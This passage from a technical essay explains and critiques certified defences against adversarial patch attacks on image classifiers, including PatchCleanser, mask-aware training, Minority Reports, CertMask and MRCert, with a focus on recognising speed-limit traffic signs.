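Certified patch defences have a narrower aim than VHAGaR. For a single photograph, they try to prove that no patch up to a given size can change its label, whatever the patch contains and wherever it is placed. This is feasible even for photograph classifiers with millions of parameters, which are far too large for OccRob or VHAGaR.

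These defences use a list of regions instead of a norm-ball radius. For a 5×5 patch on a 32×32 image, the list has 784 regions, one for each possible position.

### One box for each position

As described earlier, Chiang and colleagues use a separate box of pixel intervals for each patch position, in which only the pixels under the patch can vary. For position l, interval bounds give m_y(l), a lower limit on the correct label's lead over the wrong label y. The proof succeeds if

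min over all positions l of m_y(l) > 0 for every wrong label y.

The bounds are loose unless the network is specially trained to tighten them, and this training lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures. For 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, the best network Chiang and colleagues trained had a certified accuracy of 30.3%. It classified 47.8% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with about 89% for the same design with ordinary training. Training on all patch positions would have taken almost 15 days, so they trained on only a few per picture and checked all of them only in the final test. They thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

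### Limiting how far a patch can reach

Later defences limit how much of the classifier's evidence a patch can affect. In *de-randomised smoothing*, the program classifies many small pieces of the image separately and takes a vote. Suppose it cuts a 32×32 image into 32 overlapping bands, each four columns wide, with the last few wrapping around the edge. A patch five pixels wide touches at most 4 + 5 − 1 = 8 bands. In each band, the attacker can move at most one vote from the correct label to a rival, which shortens the lead by two. A lead of more than 16 votes therefore proves that no patch of that width can change the label.

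Other defences apply the same idea inside the network, using features that each depend on a small window of the image, but a small window often contains too little to recognise an object. According to *PatchCleanser*, the best earlier certified defences labelled only about 55% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 80–90% for undefended classifiers. Their best certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the image was 26.0%.

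### Hiding a patch without knowing where it is

PatchCleanser leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to hide the patch with masks. It uses enough masks that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is. If neighboring masks start s pixels apart and the patch is p pixels wide, each mask must be p + s − 1 pixels wide.

For a 5×5 patch on a 32×32 image, with s = 5, the masks are 9 pixels wide and start at columns 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 23. A patch starting anywhere from column 0 to 4 fits under the first mask, one starting from 5 to 9 fits under the second, and so on. Using the same six positions vertically gives 36 masks of 9×9 pixels, and each of the 784 possible patch positions fits entirely under at least one of them.

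The defence doesn't know which mask hides the patch, so it compares the classifier's answers:

1. It applies each mask on its own. If all the resulting labels agree, it returns that label.
2. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose label differs from the majority and adds every mask in the set as a second one. If none of these additions changes the label, it returns that label.
3. If no mask passes this test, it returns the majority label.

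Suppose there are only three masks, and mask 2 covers a sticker that makes a "35" sign look like "85". The table shows the label for each pair of masks. Pairing a mask with itself means applying only that mask.

| First mask | With mask 1 | With mask 2 | With mask 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask 1 | 85 | 35 | 85 |
| Mask 2 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Mask 3 | 85 | 35 | 85 |

With each of the three masks applied alone, the classifier predicts 85, 35 and 85, so the majority is wrong. But with mask 2 in place, it still predicts 35 whichever second mask is added, so the defence returns "35".

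#### Why the answer is always right

The proof needs one condition, *two-mask correctness*: the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. Let A be a mask that hides the whole patch. Once A is in place, the patched image and the clean image are identical, so every pair that includes A gives the correct label. In the table, A's row and column contain only correct labels, whatever the attacker does elsewhere. Each step of the rule is then safe:

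- Step 1 returns a label only if all single masks agree on it. A gives the correct label, so the shared label is correct.
- Step 2 returns a label only if it fills a whole row. Every row crosses A's column, where the label is correct.
- Step 3 could fail only if the majority label were wrong. But then A would disagree with the majority, its whole row would be correct, and step 2 would already have returned the correct label.

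To certify an image, a program runs the classifier on the clean image under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, this takes 666 predictions, 630 for pairs of different masks and 36 for single masks. The program doesn't need to test different patch contents, because the proof replaces arbitrary content with plain squares in known positions, which it can test directly.

The guarantee requires the classifier to label images correctly under much more occlusion than the attacker can cause. A 5×5 patch covers 2.4% of a 32×32 image, while two 9×9 masks can cover almost 16%. Certifying an image also requires its clean version and true label, which a camera on the road doesn't have. Certified accuracy is therefore an estimate from labelled test images, and a driver can't use it to determine whether the sign ahead is one of the certified ones.

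#### Results on photographs

On ImageNet, masking barely reduced ordinary accuracy. A vision transformer labelled 84.8% of the photographs correctly on its own and 83.9% with PatchCleanser. Its certified accuracy was the 62.1% mentioned earlier. This fell to 20.5% for a patch of 112×112 pixels, a quarter of the photograph.

Those results are for one square patch. A strip of tape is long and thin, so *PatchCleanser* also tests a larger set of masks that covers every rectangle of up to 1% of the image. On 500 photographs, certified accuracy was 49.8% against these rectangles, compared with 68.2% against a 1% square. It was 45.8% against two 1% squares and 63.2% against a single 2% square.

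### Why almost no traffic signs passed

ImageNet objects are often recognisable with a piece missing. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to the German traffic signs of GTSRB, which come in 43 classes. They tested two networks on 2,000 randomly chosen signs:

- a small convolutional network with 0.73 million parameters, using 32×32-pixel images, 5×5 patches and the 36 masks described above
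- a ResNet-50 with 23.6 million parameters, using 128×128-pixel images, 20×20 patches and 36 masks of 38×38 pixels

With normal training, the networks labelled 97.9% and 99.2% of the unaltered signs correctly without any defence. PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of the signs, or about 34 and 96 of the 2,000.

Certified accuracy drops because the masks often hide the symbol that identifies the sign. For the small network, a single mask at the border produced an error rate of about 3%, but each of the four masks over the centre produced an error rate of 50–59%. The mask with the 59% error rate alone limits certified accuracy to at most 41%. The rest of the drop must come from signs that are misclassified under a different mask or only under a pair of masks, and Saxena and colleagues don't separate the two.

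With the small network, PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed limit signs in the sample. These signs all have the same red ring, so "30", "50" and "80" look alike once the digits are covered.

### Training with the defence's own masks

Saxena and colleagues then trained the same networks on signs covered by pairs of masks from the defence. They drew the first mask uniformly from all 36. They drew the second from the 16 central masks half of the time and from all 36 otherwise, so it was central about 72% of the time, versus 44% under a uniform draw. Every training image had at least one mask. They did not change the decision rule or the certification, so the proof still holds.

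| Network and training | Clean signs, no defence | Clean signs, with defence | Certified | Patched signs, no defence | Patched signs, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 97.9% | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network, mask-aware | 97.3% | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, normal | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

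PatchCleanser slightly lowered accuracy on patched signs when the classifier was trained normally, because the masks caused more errors than they prevented. It raised accuracy after mask-aware training.

The last column shows results against one attack, which placed each patch at random and optimised it to mislead the undefended network, without accounting for the masks. A stronger attack could cause more errors, but not on the certified signs. The accuracy of the defended, mask-aware ResNet-50 under the best possible attack on these signs therefore lies between 60.0% and 85.7%.

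Saxena and colleagues report that mask-aware training lowered the defended networks' accuracy on clean signs by 0.6 and 2.4 points. Someone deciding whether to install the defence would instead compare it with an ordinary network. By that comparison, the ResNet-50's error rate on clean signs rises nearly eightfold, from 0.8% to 6.3%.

#### How much of the gain is new

A gain of more than 50 points is too large to be sampling error, although each network was trained only once with each method. But the comparison favours the new method, because the normal training in the sign experiment included no masks. PatchCleanser's published results come from classifiers trained with Cutout, using two random 128×128 masks on each 224×224 picture. Cutout is optional in PatchCleanser, so the comparison is legitimate, but ordinary Cutout might have produced much of the same improvement.

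*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a stronger alternative called "Greedy Cutout". During training, it tries each mask on the picture, keeps the one that raises the network's error most, and then chooses a second mask the same way. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, *CertMask* lists a certified accuracy of 64.9% for a version of this method, only 2.8 points above PatchCleanser with ordinary Cutout. It is unknown whether the gap would be larger on traffic signs.

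#### From pixels to a real sticker

The experiment used only digital patches, and Saxena and colleagues name physical stickers as future work. If a sign 60 cm across exactly fills the width of a 32-pixel-wide image, five pixels cover about 9 cm. The two-inch piece of tape on the McAfee speed limit sign would fit inside a 9 cm square.

However, a sticker exactly five pixels wide that lies between grid lines changes six columns, and a 9-pixel mask may miss one of them. Saxena and colleagues write that their masks cover patches "across continuous offsets", but this is wrong for a patch five pixels wide. For the guarantee to hold in every position, the sticker must be at most four pixels wide, or about 7.5 cm. Blur from the camera or from resizing the photograph would reduce this limit further.

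### Should "30" survive a mask over the digits?

Chiang and colleagues write that a label should stay the same if the patch is small and doesn't cover much of the object. Area is a poor guide for speed limit signs, because one 9×9 mask covers about 8% of the image but can hide most of what distinguishes "30" from "80".

If the digits are completely hidden, the picture contains no valid evidence of the number. A network that still outputs "30" is either guessing or using irrelevant cues such as the background or the lighting. Mask-aware training could encourage this, because its bias towards central masks pushes the network to use the edges of the sign. That is sensible for a stop sign, which has an eight-sided outline, but not for a speed limit sign.

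It isn't clear how far this happened, because Saxena and colleagues don't report how many speed limit signs were certified after mask-aware training. The ResNet-50's 60.0% amounts to 1,200 signs, and the sample contained 1,349 signs that weren't speed limits, so it's possible that no speed limit sign was certified. Or many may have been certified because the masks left part of a digit visible. One could test this by covering all the digits completely. If the network still predicted the right limit much more often than chance, it would be using evidence that it shouldn't.

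#### Two holes are unavoidable

PatchCleanser could use smaller masks, but it would then need more of them:

| Distance between masks | Mask size | Number of masks | Predictions needed to certify one sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels | 9×9 | 36 | 666 |
| 3 pixels | 7×7 | 100 | 5,050 |
| 1 pixel | 5×5 | 784 | 307,720 |

On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 44.3% with the fastest setting to 62.2% with 36 masks, and larger sets added little. Larger sets might help more with traffic signs, since smaller masks would leave more of the digits visible, but Saxena and colleagues tested only sets of 36.

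Even with masks no larger than the patch, the classifier must recognise the sign with two regions covered. No other patch defence can avoid this requirement. Suppose a "30" sign and an "80" sign differ only in two regions, C and D, each small enough to fit under a patch. If an attacker copies C from the "80" sign onto the "30" sign, the new image differs from the "30" sign only in C and from the "80" sign only in D, so a single patch could have produced it from either sign. Any defence gives this image a single label, which must be wrong for one of the two signs.

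A "3" differs from an "8" mainly in the two gaps on its left side. If only one gap is closed, the digit could be a "3" with a sticker over one gap or an "8" with part of its outline covered. If a single patch can close both gaps, an attacker can turn one valid sign into another, so it is impossible to certify both signs, however well the classifier is trained.

#### Raising an alarm instead

Alternatively, the proof could show only that the system never returns a wrong number. The system could then answer "unreadable" when something covers the digits. Minority Reports, a defence from 2020, works roughly this way. It moves a mask over the image and raises an alarm if the predicted labels disagree in a way that suggests a patch.

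In the simplest version, any disagreement between predictions triggers the alarm, and the proof needs only single masks. If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every mask, the mask that hides a patch still gives the correct label. If the predictions under the other masks all match that label, the answer is correct. If any of them differs, the alarm goes off. With 36 masks, the proof takes 36 predictions instead of 666.

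In a comparison on ImageNet with a 2% patch, Minority Reports reached a certified accuracy of up to 74.3%, but with lower clean accuracy. At a clean accuracy of about 84%, both defences reached a certified accuracy of roughly 60%, so the weaker guarantee brought no clear gain there.

Alarms also let an attacker who can't make a car misread a sign stop it from reading the sign at all, which *PatchCleanser* describes as a serious problem for cars without a human driver. In a car with a driver, a warning that the speed limit is unreadable may be much better than a wrong limit.

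False alarms are a bigger problem for speed-limit signs. The normally trained small network misclassified about 3% of them under a border mask and up to 59% under a central one. The two masks must therefore have produced different labels on at least 56% of clean signs, which would have set off the simple alarm.

A classifier could instead output "speed limit, number hidden" when a mask covers the digits, and the system could ignore that output when it checks for disagreements. This would remove many false alarms, but also the guarantee. If an attacker pastes an "80" over the "30", the mask that hides the patch gives "number hidden" and all the others may give "80". The system would then return "80" without an alarm. When one mask can hide the whole number, a system that uses only the image can't both keep false alarms rare and protect against a pasted number. It would need other information,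 such as a map of speed limits.

### One round of masks, or four masks at once

Recent work on masking has tried to reduce the computation needed for certification and to extend certification to images that may already contain a patch. *CertMask* (2025) uses one round of masking, with masks that overlap so that at least k of them hide the patch, wherever it is. If all predictions agree, the defence returns their label. If they disagree, it returns the label that appears exactly k times, or the majority label if there is none. The paper reports 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet with k = 6 against a patch covering 2% of the image, 13.4 points above PatchCleanser.

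That number should be read with caution because the paper's four theorems don't prove that the decision rule returns the correct label. They are about how many masks are needed to cover a patch k times, and the rule can still fail. Suppose six masks hide the patch completely and a seventh leaves only a thin sliver of it visible. The classifier may give the correct label, "35", under all seven and "85" under every other mask. No label then appears exactly six times, so the rule returns the majority label, "85", even if the classifier was correct under every mask on the clean image.

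The 75.5% may therefore measure something close to the single-mask condition that is enough to raise an alarm. It is similar to the 74.3% for Minority Reports. CertMask also used smaller masks than PatchCleanser (48×48 pixels instead of 64×64), which makes the condition easier to meet.

The claim that CertMask needs less computation than PatchCleanser is also doubtful. The number of classifier runs grows in proportion to the number of masks in CertMask, and with the square of the number of masks in PatchCleanser. But for a 32×32 patch, CertMask's formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, so it needs more runs than the 666 that PatchCleanser needs with 36 masks.

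#### Certifying a photograph that may already have a patch

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses PatchCleanser's need for a clean image and its true label. Replacing the true label with the classifier's own prediction, and checking that it stays the same under every pair of masks, cannot certify a successfully attacked version of a certifiable image. The patch has changed the prediction, and the mask that hides the patch changes it back, so the check fails.

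MRCert issues a certificate in either of two cases:

- The label of the image stays the same under every choice of three masks.
- There is one mask after which adding any three more never changes the label.

The second case allows for a patch already in the input, since the first mask can hide it. If a clean image keeps its correct label under every choice of four masks, every version of it with one patch is guaranteed to get the correct label and a certificate. Zhou and colleagues call this *round-trip* certification. It assumes that the input has at most one patch. The certificate shows only that the label matches the one for the clean image, so if the classifier mislabels a clean sign, the wrong label can still be certified.

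On ImageNet, 38.7% of photographs met the round-trip condition for 16×16 patches and 15.6% for 32×32 patches. In a test with real attacks on 500 photographs, MRCert correctly labeled and certified 35.1% of the successfully attacked ones with the smaller patch and 24.8% with the larger. PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, certified none of them.

The next table compares the defences against patches of about the same size. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 rows use vision transformers, except those for interval bounds.

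| Defence | Images | Patch, share of image | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds (Chiang and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 47.8% | 30.3% |
| PatchCleanser | CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 98.7% | 89.1% |
| PatchCleanser with mask-aware ResNet-50 | GTSRB | 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% |
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| CertMask (decision rule not proved) | ImageNet | 2% | 84.5% | 75.5% |
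| MRCert | ImageNet | 2% | 81.3% | 39.5% |

Certification is slow but feasible. Zhou and colleagues took 34 hours on one graphics card to run certification on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, or about 2.4 seconds each, and they list 38–40 hours for PatchCleanser. In everyday use, PatchCleanser took 0.67 seconds per photograph with 36 masks and 0.08 seconds at its fastest setting. Even the fastest setting is slow for a car that has to read signs in live video.

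The fairest comparison for the signs is probably PatchCleanser's result with a similar ResNet on CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy was 78.8%. Certified accuracy was only 60.0% on the signs, although an undefended network classifies them almost perfectly. MRCert would be even harder to use on the signs, since four 9×9 masks can hide almost a third of a 32×32 sign.
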